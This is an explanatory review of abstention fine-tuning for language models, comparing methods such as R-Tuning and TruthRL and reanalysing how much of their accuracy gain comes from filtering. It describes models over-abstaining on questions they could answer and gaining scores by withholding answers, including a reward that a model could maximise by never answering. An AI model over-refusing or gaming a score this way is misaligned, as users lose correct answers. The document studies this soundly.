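# What abstention fine-tuning does to attempted answers and to general capabilities

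## How models are trained to abstain, and what the training might change

A large language model writes text using statistical patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing. When a user asks for a fact the model lacks, such as the birthday of a little-known scientist, it often gives a plausible but wrong answer, which researchers call a hallucination. To reduce hallucinations, developers can use abstention fine-tuning, which further trains a finished model (the starting model) to reply "I don't know" when its answer would probably be wrong.

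*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, uses "abstention" more broadly, for any refusal to answer, whether because the question has no good answer, the model lacks the knowledge, or answering would conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. Abstention fine-tuning concerns only the lack of knowledge. An "I don't know" is supposed to be evidence about what the model knows, whereas a refusal to explain how to build a bomb is not, because the model may have the instructions stored in full.

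### Why ordinary training favours guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace guessing to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern. For example, a model can't infer a person's birthday from their name. If a birthday appears only once in the collection, the model has hardly any basis for telling the true date from 364 false ones. But sentences that state birthdays are common, so a model that imitates the text well will state one anyway. Kalai and colleagues predict that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model will hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would imitate human writing very poorly.

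Later training could correct this, but developers guide it with tests that mostly give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If the model's chance of being right is p, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing scores higher however small p is. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the other gives partial credit at best. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue in *R-Tuning* that ordinary fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs also teaches a model to guess, because every target text is an answer, whether or not the model had any means of knowing it.

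Penalizing errors can make abstaining score better than guessing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and an error loses t/(1−t) points, where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, attempting it earns p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) points on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point therefore sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 points sets it at 90%. Every method of abstention training has some such threshold, whether explicit or implicit.

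### Supervised training

The older family of methods, for which R-Tuning has become the usual name, works by rewriting the training data:

1. Put each training question to the starting model, usually several times, and grade the answers against a reference.
2. Mark the question as known or unknown according to how many of the answers were correct.
3. For known questions, keep a correct answer as the target text. For unknown ones, make the target "I don't know".
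4. Fine-tune on the whole set, adjusting the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that each target becomes more probable as the reply to its question.

Methods differ mostly in where they draw the line between known and unknown questions. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) compute an "expected accuracy", the share of the model's sampled responses that are correct, and count a question as known only if this share reaches a chosen threshold. One of their variants labels each response separately, so a question with nine correct samples and one wrong sample enters the data nine times with an answer and once with "I don't know". At the lenient extreme, the baseline version in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws 256 responses per question and relabels the question "I don't know" only if all 256 are wrong. A question that the model gets right once in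 256 tries therefore keeps its reference answer, and training pushes the model to give an answer it almost never gets right. A strict threshold instead trains the model to say "I don't know" to questions it often answers correctly.

The methods also differ in their target texts. Yang and colleagues use a correct response that the model itself produced, which keeps the training text close to what the model would have written anyway. The main version of R-Tuning tests the starting model once on each question, keeps the reference answer in every case, and adds "I am sure" if the model was right or "I am unsure" if it was wrong. This also trains the model on correct answers to questions it had missed, which might teach it a few of those answers. Only a variant of R-Tuning replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty.

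Some teams save memory with *LoRA* (2021), which freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to each layer.

All these recipes share a weakness. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, the labels describe the model as it was when it was sampled, so they go out of date as fine-tuning changes the model.

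### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs no relabelled data. The model answers a training question, a grader scores the response, and an update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Each round uses responses from the current model, so the scores reflect what it can currently do. TruthRL, the best-known example, gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

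The usual update rule is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question, compares each response's score with the group's average, and makes above-average responses more likely and the others less likely.

Scoring abstentions at zero matters because each response's reward is compared with the group average. In a group of one abstention and one error, a grader that gives −1 to everything except a correct answer scores both the same, so the update favors neither. The three-valued reward (+1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention, −1 for an error) favors the abstention. In a larger group, the effect depends on the other responses. If eight responses include two correct, five wrong and one abstention, the average reward is −0.375, so the abstention is above average and becomes more probable. With five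 correct and two wrong, the average is +0.375, so the abstention becomes less probable. The break-even point is a 50% chance of being right, which *TIAR* (2026) identifies as a fixed threshold implicit in this reward. The reward therefore favors abstaining on a question the model gets right 40% of the time.

Most such training also includes a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which reduces the reward as the model's word probabilities move away from those of a reference copy, usually the starting model. This discourages changes that don't raise the reward by more than the penalty.

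How much the KL penalty matters depends on the reward. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 to any response that contains no factual contradiction and 0 to the rest, so an abstention receives the same reward as a correct answer. A model could get the maximum reward by never answering. Chen and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to keep the starting model's correct answers probable.

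### Six things that can happen to an answer

Suppose that before abstention fine-tuning, a model attempts all of 100 questions and gets 60 right. After fine-tuning, the same questions fall into six groups. The counts below are invented.

| Before | After | Questions | What it means for a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 45 | The user still gets the correct answer. |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | The user gets a falsehood where there used to be a correct answer. |
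| Right | Abstained | 12 | The user loses a correct answer, but at least knows to look elsewhere. |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | The user gains a correct answer. |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | The user still gets a falsehood, perhaps a different one. |
| Wrong | Abstained | 25 | The user gets an admission of ignorance in place of a falsehood. |

The training aims to produce the change in the last row. Strict filtering withholds some answers and changes none, so the right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right rows would both be zero. Zhang and colleagues (2026) use these six groups to split a model's error rate into answering ability (how often its answers are right) and distinguishing ability (how well it picks out its wrong answers to withhold).

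A starting model may already abstain sometimes, which is why an earlier version of the table, by Yang and colleagues, has nine cells. Also, a model that picks its words partly at random will get some borderline questions right on one run and wrong on the next without any training in between, so a few of the changes between right and wrong are noise. Yang and colleagues remove that source of noise by having the model choose the most probable word at every step.

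### The measures

The same 100 questions yield all the figures that studies report.

| Measure | Calculation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | answers given ÷ all questions | 100% | 63% |
| Attempted-answer accuracy | correct answers ÷ answers given | 60% | 79% |
| Overall accuracy | correct answers ÷ all questions | 60% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong answers ÷ all questions | 40% | 13% |
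| Forced-answer accuracy | correct answers ÷ all questions, with abstention forbidden | 60% | 60% |
| Over-abstention | abstentions on questions the starting model got right ÷ all questions it got right | – | 20% |

Risk is one minus attempted-answer accuracy, here 21%. Measuring forced-answer accuracy requires a second run, in which the researcher tells the model to give its best guess. The 60% in the table assumes that the model repeats its 63 answers and gets 10 of the other 37 right, all of them among the 12 correct answers it had withheld. The total then matches the starting model's, but the model has lost five correct answers (three that turned wrong and two it could not recover) and gained five others. Only a question-by-question comparison would reveal these changes.

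Papers use different names for these accuracy measures. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, calls attempted-answer accuracy "correct given attempted" and overall accuracy "overall correct". *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) keeps both terms. The survey by Wen and colleagues calls attempted-answer accuracy "reliable accuracy". R-Tuning calls it just "accuracy", computed only over the questions the model is willing to answer, so a reader who mistakes it for overall accuracy would think overall accuracy had risen from 60% to 79% when it had fallen from 60% to 50%.

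Over-abstention is ambiguous in a different way, because its denominator varies. Yang and colleagues measure it as a share of the questions the starting model got right, as the table does. The survey's formula uses all questions that human annotators consider answerable. If all 100 questions are answerable, that formula gives 37% instead of 20%, because abstaining on a question the model would have missed also counts as over-abstention.

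No single score settles the matter, because each depends on how much an abstention is worth. Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that overall accuracy counts an abstention the same as an error, while the hallucination rate counts it the same as a correct answer. The index in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts errors from correct answers, which puts an abstention halfway between the two and gives a model that never answers a score of zero. On this index, the imaginary model improves from 20 to 37, but the score alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from better answers and how much from more abstentions.

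### Three questions and the studies that can answer them

After abstention training, a model's attempted answers may be more accurate because the model has learned to answer better or only because it withholds answers that would have been wrong. Both are possible because both recipes usually train on correct answers alongside abstentions. Arithmetic can establish how much filtering alone could raise attempted-answer accuracy. A study that tracks individual questions before and after training can then count how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Even a complete count can't show that learning to abstain caused the changes, since training only for accuracy might have corrected the same questions. Isolating that effect requires a comparison at matched coverage, where both systems answer the same share of questions. The natural comparison is with a model that had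 no abstention training (the starting model, or one trained only for accuracy), with a separate program withholding its least confident answers.

Fine-tuning a model on "I don't know" makes that reply more probable and the alternatives less so. When the model stops giving a correct answer, it may still have the answer intact (suppression), or the training may have damaged it (knowledge loss). Forced-answer tests can help distinguish the two, because a model that gives the answer when it has to guess must still have it. A failure to give the answer is harder to interpret, since the instruction to guess may not have overcome the new habit of abstaining. In that case, it can help to look for traces of the answer in the model's internal activity.

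Another question is whether the training harms other abilities. It could, because the weights it adjusts are also used for mathematics, programming and conversation. The direct test is to run a suite of benchmarks on the model before and after training. Chen and colleagues, for instance, use eight that cover instruction following and chat, reasoning, and code. When scores drop, ablations (repeat training runs with one ingredient changed, such as the strength of the KL penalty) can identify the cause. Observing released models provides weaker evidence on all three questions, because a developer changes many things at once between versions.

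## The arithmetic of attempted-answer accuracy

Suppose a starting model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If a program then withholds 30 of the 100 answers and changes none, attempted-answer accuracy can be anywhere from 43% to 86%, depending only on which 30 it withholds. Attempted-answer accuracy can therefore rise a lot after abstention fine-tuning even if the model answers no better than before.

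### What filtering can and cannot do

Suppose the program picks the 30 answers at random. On average it withholds 18 right answers and 12 wrong ones, leaving 42 right out of 70, so attempted-answer accuracy stays at 60%. With so few questions, chance typically moves that figure up or down by about three points. The hallucination rate falls from 40% to 28%, even though, as Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out, random withholding doesn't improve any decision.

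A perfect program would withhold only wrong answers for as long as there were any. Write A for the starting model's forced-answer accuracy and c for coverage. Out of N questions, the program releases cN answers, of which at most AN can be right, so

best attempted-answer accuracy from filtering = the smaller of 1 and A/c.

At 70% coverage, attempted-answer accuracy can be at most 60/70, or 85.7%. At 60% coverage or below, it can reach 100%, because the program can withhold all 40 wrong answers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) states the same bound for classifiers, models that assign each input to a category. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) tests the bound by simulation. It generates artificial predictions with a chosen accuracy and scores every correct prediction above every incorrect one, and the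 results match the bound exactly. This confirms the algebra, but a real filter would need to know which answers were correct to do as well.

Filtering can't raise overall accuracy above A, because it can remove right answers but never add any. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple filter in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They had a model answer each question twice and then judge whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. On SimpleQA, the filter reduced both errors and overall accuracy for each of four leading 2025 models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), so anyone choosing between systems by overall accuracy would have rejected the filter.

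The rule can be used to check published results. If a model's overall accuracy after abstention fine-tuning is above A by more than chance would explain, some of its answers must have changed from wrong to right. A has to come from a run in which the starting model answers every question, because its abstentions would otherwise make A too low.

The test is informative only when a model passes it. A model can correct several answers and still score below A because it withholds more right answers than it corrects. A model that abstains on more than 40 of the 100 questions gives fewer than 60 answers, so its overall accuracy is below 60% even if all of them are right.

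### The risk-coverage curve

Without an answer key, a filter has to rely on a confidence score, withholding every answer that scores below a threshold. Lowering the threshold releases more answers, usually including more doubtful ones. The risk-coverage curve plots risk (the error rate among released answers) against coverage for every possible threshold.

The curve comes from selective prediction, a field much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that may reject an input instead of classifying it, and worked out the best rejection rule and how the error rate depends on the rejection rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, named the risk-coverage trade-off and described its two ends. At one end, the system must classify every input with as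 few errors as possible, and at the other, it must classify as many inputs as possible with no errors. A system can avoid all errors by rejecting every input, so a low risk means little without the coverage beside it.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought the method to modern neural networks. One of their networks correctly classified about 93.5% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. When they set a threshold meant to keep errors below 1%, it answered for 78.6% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the answers it withheld to reach that error rate were correct.

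Their results on ImageNet, a much larger collection, show how much the error rate depends on the confidence score. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% when they ranked answers by the probability the network gave its top choice, and more than 20% when they ranked answers by how much the output varied as they randomly switched off parts of the network. Both methods ranked the same network's answers, so the whole difference came from the ranking.

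Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap between real filters and the perfect one to five causes: inputs with no predictable answer, models too weak for the task, scores that put answers in the wrong order, the randomness of finite test sets, and practical faults such as test data that differ from the training data. Their analysis also explains why recalibration does so little to close the gap. Recalibration rescales the scores so that, for example, answers scored at 80% are right 80% of the time, but it usually leaves the answers in the same order, and the order determines the curve.

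*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model Qwen3-14B, which scored its own answers, on 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Averaged over confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%, the filter released 71% of answers before recalibration and only 20.2% afterwards, and the error rate among released answers fell from 35.7% to 23.0%. The ranking of answers was equally good before and after, with a randomly chosen right answer outscoring a randomly chosen wrong one 77.9% of the time. Recalibration had moved the system to a better point on the same trade-off between error rate and share of answers released.

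An external filter can operate at any point on its curve because its threshold is adjustable. A model that decides for itself when to abstain usually provides only one point, so researchers match the two methods' coverage by changing the filter's threshold.

### Why a single score misleads

Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of 10,000 questions, the first gives 495 right answers and 5 wrong ones, while the second gives 7,200 right and 800 wrong.

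| Score | Answers 5% of questions | Answers 80% of questions | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted-answer accuracy | 99% | 90% | First model |
| Hallucination rate | 0.05% | 8% | First model |
| Overall accuracy | 4.95% | 72% | Second model |
| Right minus wrong, as a share of all questions | 4.9% | 64% | Second model |

None of the four scores shows which model is better at identifying its own errors. If the second model gave only its most confident 5% of answers, it might also get 99% or more of them right. Attempted-answer accuracy alone is not enough to measure reliability, because a model can raise it just by answering only easier questions.

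Kalai and colleagues show the same effect in two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its overall accuracy is slightly lower. When they add the scoring rule to each question, telling the models when a wrong answer would not be penalized, GPT-5-mini has higher accuracy as well.

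### Splitting risk into two parts

Comparing two systems at the same coverage prevents either from gaining just by abstaining more. Zhang and colleagues derive a formula that splits any remaining difference in risk into a part due to answering ability and a part due to distinguishing ability.

Suppose fine-tuning leaves the 100 questions like this:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Abstained after | Total |
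|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 52 | 2 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 11 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 57 | 13 | 30 | 100 |

The model started with 40 errors. It corrected five wrong answers and changed two right ones to wrong, a net reduction of three errors. It also withheld 24 answers that had been wrong. That left 40 − 3 − 24 = 13 errors among 70 attempted answers, a risk of 18.6%.

To get the general formula, divide each of these counts by the number of answers given, cN:

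r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r(c) is the risk at coverage c, and r₀ is the starting model's risk when it answers everything. G_ans measures answering ability as the number of corrected answers minus the number of broken ones, divided by the number of answers given. G_dis measures distinguishing ability as the share of abstentions that fall on questions the starting model got wrong. In the example, r₀ is 40%, G_ans is 3/70 (4.3%) and G_dis is 24/30 (80%), so the formula gives 40/70 − 3/70 − (30/70 × 24/30) = 13/70.

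The first term, 40/70, is the risk the model would have if all 30 abstentions had replaced correct answers and nothing else had changed. The other two terms are the improvements on that worst case. Two systems built from the same starting model and compared at the same coverage have the same first term and the same factor (1 − c)/c, so any difference in their risk must come from G_ans or G_dis.

The next table compares the trained model with three filters that leave the starting model's answers alone, all at 70% coverage.

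| System | G_ans | G_dis | Errors in 70 answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random filter (on average) | 0 | 40% | 28 | 40.0% |
| Filter that withholds the same 30 answers as the trained model | 0 | 80% | 16 | 22.9% |
| Trained model | 4.3% | 80% | 13 | 18.6% |
| Perfect filter | 0 | 100% | 10 | 14.3% |

Withholding answers would by itself have cut the risk from 40% to 22.9%, which is four-fifths of the total improvement. Changed answers account for the remaining 4.3 points. The quick test from earlier does not detect this second effect, because overall accuracy fell from the starting model's 60% to 57% even though the model corrected more answers than it made wrong.

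A random filter has a G_dis of r₀, not zero. A G_dis of 80% is therefore good if the starting model is wrong on 40% of questions, but no better than random if it is wrong on 80%. The maximum G_dis also depends on how many questions the model abstains on. If the model in the example abstained on 50 questions, at most 40 of those abstentions could fall on wrong answers, so even a perfect filter would score only 80%. G_dis figures from different models or different coverage levels therefore aren't directly comparable.

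Small values of G_ans may be noise. An outside filter changes no answers, so its G_ans should be zero. But Zhang and colleagues got 0.25 and 0.32 percentage points in two of 27 measurements, because the same model with the same settings didn't always produce the same answer.

### When answering pays

How much a system should answer depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Terven and colleagues score a right answer at 1 − t, an error at −t and an abstention at 0. This is the penalty rule from the previous section with every score multiplied by 1 − t, so the threshold is still t. An answer with probability p of being right scores p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t on average, which is positive only when p is above t. With t at 85%, a right answer gains 0.15 points and an error loses 0.85, so it takes nearly six right answers to make up for one error.

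Halving TruthRL's rewards of +1, 0 and −1 gives the same scores as setting the threshold t to 50%. Changing the reward for abstaining changes the threshold. If that reward is a, and right answers still get +1 and errors −1, answering has an average reward of 2p − 1, which is higher than a only when p is above (1 + a)/2. Zhang and colleagues train models with abstention rewards of +0.5 and −0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 75% and 25%, but the coverage of their trained models barely changes with the reward.

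This is essentially Chow's rule, which rejects an input when the expected loss from classifying it exceeds the loss from rejecting it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) restate the rule in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* and prove that two other goals lead to the same kind of strategy. One is the highest coverage that keeps risk under a limit, and the other is the lowest risk that keeps coverage above a minimum. In each case, the best system accepts the inputs whose expected error is below a cutoff. An ideal system would therefore respond to a change in the reward by moving to a different point on its risk-coverage curve.

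A model that follows a 50% threshold perfectly will usually have an attempted-answer accuracy well above 50%, because the threshold is a minimum for each answer, while accuracy is an average over all of them. If the model has a 95% chance of being right on half of the questions it answers and a 55% chance on the other half, its attempted-answer accuracy is 75%.

The average score over all questions is c × (1 − r − t), where r is the risk. It is positive only when attempted-answer accuracy is above t. The model that answers 80% of questions scores higher than the one that answers 5% unless the threshold is above about 89%. The cautious model is therefore the better choice only if one error does more harm than about 8.4 right answers do good.

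A scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain, but, as Terven and colleagues note, it doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its own chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues stated the rule in each question they gave four models. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four had negative scores when answering without the consistency filter, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

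### What a positive G_ans leaves unexplained

Zhang and colleagues measure a positive G_ans for TruthRL in every setting they test, but the formula doesn't show why. Abstention training also gives the model practice at answering, and that practice may be the cause. If so, training for accuracy alone might have worked as well. Zhang and colleagues cite a precedent from Feng and colleagues (2023), who observed that image and other classifiers trained to classify and reject at the same time can do better because they classify more accurately, without being any better at choosing what to reject.

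G_ans can also be positive when the model hasn't become better at answering. Imagine 20 questions on which the model is effectively tossing a coin. The starting model gets 10 right. Fine-tuning changes some answers, and the new model also gets 10 right, but only five are the same questions. Suppose the new model can identify its 10 wrong answers and withholds exactly those. Among the 10 it gives, five were wrong before and none has gone from right to wrong, so G_ans is 50%. Of the 10 it withholds, only five were wrong before, so G_dis is also 50%. The model's skill is in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but half of the credit goes to G_ans.

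Both terms use the starting model's answers as their reference, so when fine-tuning turns a right answer into a wrong one and the model then withholds it, the damage doesn't count against G_ans and the sensible abstention counts against G_dis. The total risk is still correct, but the split between the two terms is reliable only if few answers change for reasons unrelated to knowledge.

The counts also don't show whether the model still has the six right answers it withheld in the worked example.

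## Before-and-after studies of supervised abstention training

In 2023 and 2024, several teams tested models, mostly early Llama models, on the same questions before and after abstention training. They found that accuracy on the questions the models attempted rose sharply. The claim that learning to say "I don't know" also improves a model's remaining answers comes from these studies.

### How much of the early gain was filtering

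In R-Tuning, Zhang and colleagues trained three pretrained models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. One dataset was ParaRel, which asks for simple facts such as a person's citizenship. They trained on 5,575 of its questions and tested on 5,584 others from the same subject areas. For the variant that replaces missed answers with phrases such as "It is not known", they also report the starting model's accuracy on only the questions that the trained model attempted. Most studies leave this figure out.

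| Model | Starting model, all questions | Coverage after training | Starting model, answered questions only | Trained model, answered questions only | Ordinary fine-tuning, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 36.2% | 44.7% | 71.5% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | 37.8% | 44.1% | 72.2% | 86.0% | 63.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 41.5% | 44.0% | 78.5% | 87.1% | 66.5% |

The two "answered questions only" columns cover the same questions, so the difference between them is G_ans, the net share of given answers that went from wrong to right. G_ans is 11.3, 13.7 and 8.6 points for the three models. The rest of the rise in attempted-answer accuracy comes from selection, which means answering questions that the starting model already tended to get right. Selection accounts for 72% to 81% of the rise across the three models, including 37 of the 45.5 points for the 13B model.

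Learning to abstain may not be the reason the answers improved. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the 13B model's accuracy on all questions from 41.5% to 66.5%. The starting models had no training in answering questions, and the grader checked only whether the first few words of the output contained the reference answer. A starting model that gave the correct answer later in its output would have been marked wrong. Both kinds of fine-tuning teach a model to answer briefly, which could explain much of the improvement.

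MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, provides a partial check because the grader takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. The 13B model's gain on the questions it answered was smaller, at 1.9 points in familiar subjects and 4.8 in new ones. The 7B model gained 5.2 and 11.6 points, but it answered only about a tenth of the questions. Brevity is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

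Abstention training looks much less impressive when compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Out of 100 ParaRel questions, the 13B model trained to abstain gets about 38 right and 6 wrong, while the ordinarily fine-tuned model gets about 67 right and 33 wrong. If each wrong answer cancels out a right one, both score about 33. Outdated labels are a likely cause of the lost answers. The labelling rule would count 58% of the test questions as unknown, and the trained model abstains on 56%, but ordinary fine-tuning shows that the same model could have learned to answer many of them.

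### Does learning about uncertainty improve the answers?

Zhang and colleagues base their stronger claim, that learning uncertainty improves a model's answers, on a different experiment. They asked the starting model each training question ten times and measured how much its answers varied. As in the main version of R-Tuning, they kept the correct answer to every question, but they added "I am unsure" to the half of the questions with the most varied answers and "I am sure" to the other half. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second model on the answers alone and took the most common of ten sampled answers at test time. Both models answer every question, so a difference in coverage can't explain a difference in accuracy.

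At 13B, the model trained on the confidence labels answered 70.5% of ParaRel questions correctly in familiar subject areas and 48.4% in new ones, compared with 65.8% and 40.8% for the comparison model. On MMLU, its lead was smaller, at 2.3 points in familiar subjects and 1.4 in new ones. At the smallest model size, the version trained on the labels scored lower than the comparison version in familiar subjects, though both were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

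The comparison model may also have been a little weak. With ordinary fine-tuning and no majority vote, the 13B model scored 43.0% in the familiar MMLU subjects, slightly more than the 41.9% of the model with confidence labels. On ParaRel, the model with confidence labels kept its advantage.

The proposed explanation is that predicting the final "sure" or "unsure" makes the model represent its own confidence internally, which helps it answer easier questions. The confidence-trained model's stated confidence matched its accuracy better. On familiar ParaRel questions, the average gap between the two was 0.06 at 13B, against 0.23 for the comparison model. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show that the internal change caused the better answers.

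This experiment is decent evidence that confidence labels can improve accuracy. It is weak evidence about abstention, because the model never withheld an answer and trained on the correct answer to every question. Replacing answers with "I don't know" removes some of those correct answers from the training data, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues preferred to keep them in their main method.

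### Correct answers that the models stopped giving

*Alignment for Honesty* measured lost answers more directly. Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA2-Chat-13B, a model already tuned for conversation, on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and compared several labelling rules. In the table, "unknown questions withheld" is the share of questions on which the trained model abstained, out of those that neither the starting model nor the trained model answered correctly. The last column comes from a separate set of 1,000 questions, chosen because the starting model could answer them correctly.

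| Training | Overall accuracy | Over-abstention | Unknown questions withheld | Accuracy on surely known questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.71% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| None, but the prompt allows abstaining | 64.70% | 12.50% | 33.77% | 96.80% |
| Reference answers for unknown questions | 71.47% | 0% | 0% | 87.70% |
| "I don't know" if fewer than 1 in 10 samples is right | 71.30% | 9.94% | 47.70% | 95.90% |
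| The same, with confidence as a number | 69.80% | 12.38% | 61.11% | 96.00% |
| The same, with confidence in words | 73.34% | 10.68% | 58.91% | 96.80% |
| One training example for each of 10 samples | 68.88% | 15.89% | 67.72% | 96.20% |

When confidence was expressed in words, overall accuracy fell by less than half a point, even though the model abstained on 10.68% of the questions that the starting model got right. Those abstentions covered 7.9% of all questions, so accuracy would have dropped to 65.8% if nothing else had changed. Other changes must therefore have added at least 7.5 points.

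Some of them may be new correct answers. Others may be hedged replies, because this study's accuracy measure counts "I'm not sure" followed by the right answer as correct, while the over-abstention measure counts the same reply as an abstention. Yang and colleagues describe such replies as infrequent, but they can't be very rare in one case. On the surely known questions, the model trained on ten examples per question abstained in 9.4% of its replies and included the right answer in 96.2%, so at least 5.6% of the replies did both. If abstentions never counted as correct, overall accuracy would be lower than the table shows, by an unknown amount.

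Scores on the surely known questions also help separate the effect of abstention labels from that of fine-tuning in general. All the abstention-trained models lost between 3.2 and 4.1 points on these questions, but adding a sentence to the prompt that permitted abstaining lowered the score by 3.2 points without any training. Training on reference answers lowered it by 12.3 points. About a quarter of that training set consisted of answers the model could hardly have known, and Yang and colleagues suspect that training it to give them taught it to make things up. If so, replacing those answers with "I don't know" protected knowledge that ordinary fine-tuning would have damaged. Ratings of the models' helpfulness on other kinds of request hardly changed.

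The tendency to abstain carried over to other questions, and so did over-abstention. On 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have seen, the version with confidence in words abstained 79.9% of the time and the version with ten examples per question 86.2%. On a set of unambiguous questions that people had typed into Google, over-abstention rose to 13.6% for the first version and 24.4% for the second.

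A much stricter labelling rule led to far heavier losses. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the smaller Llama-2-7b-chat on about 79,000 TriviaQA questions and counted a question as known only if all ten of the model's sampled answers were correct. By that rule, the starting model knew 45.05% of the 11,313 test questions. After supervised training, the results were:

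- 28.57% of questions answered correctly
- 6.00% answered incorrectly
- 46.19% withheld that the rule classed as unknown
- 19.24% withheld that the rule classed as known.

The model attempted only 34.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on those works out to 82.6%. It abstained on 43% of the questions that it had answered correctly ten times out of ten before training. The study's headline score, the "truthful rate", is the share of responses that were either correct answers or justified abstentions, and it comes to 74.75%. This score counts an abstention as justified even when the starting model answered the question correctly nine times out of ten, so it understates what a user loses.

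Preference training recovered many of the lost answers. Cheng and colleagues first ran supervised training on half the data. From the other half, they built pairs of replies in which a correct answer was preferred to "I don't know" on known questions, and "I don't know" was preferred to a wrong answer on unknown ones. They then trained the model to favor the preferred replies. Correct answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3% of all questions, while justified abstentions fell from 46.2% to 38.6%.

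Larger models also lost fewer correct answers. After supervised training, Llama-2-70b-chat answered 57.8% of questions correctly and 8.7% incorrectly, so it attempted 66% of the questions and was right on 87% of those.

### Why different coverage makes the results hard to rank

In a side experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained the same 7B model on labels that recorded which questions two other models, Mistral and Baichuan, could answer correctly.

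| Source of the labels | Coverage | Attempted-answer accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 34.6% | 82.6% | 28.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.7% | 84.7% | 18.4% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 10.6% | 83.8% | 8.9% |

The Baichuan-trained version selected poorly which questions to answer. The starting model could reliably answer 45% of the questions, so a version that attempts only a tenth of them should be right almost every time if it selects well, but this one was right 83.8% of the time. Attempted-answer accuracy alone makes the wrong labels look slightly better because it doesn't account for this low coverage.

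The same difficulty affects the comparison of labelling rules in *Alignment for Honesty*. The version trained on ten examples per question declines to answer more unknown questions than the version that expresses its confidence in words, but it also declines more known ones. It might be better at recognizing its errors, or it might just have a lower threshold for abstaining. Telling which explanation is right requires a comparison at equal coverage, which later researchers have made for R-Tuning.

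### Re-tests on newer models

TruthRL includes R-Tuning as a baseline, on models released in 2024. This version follows the R-Tuning idea but not the original recipe, because it uses a lenient labelling rule based on 256 samples per question. Wei and colleagues trained the models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives the averages over all four sets when the models answer from memory. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

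| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Attempted-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 84.1% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 21.3% | 78.7% | 100% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 21.1% | 46.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B | None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 85.2% | 37.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 100% | 24.8% |
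| Llama3.1-8B | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 53.4% | 37.3% |

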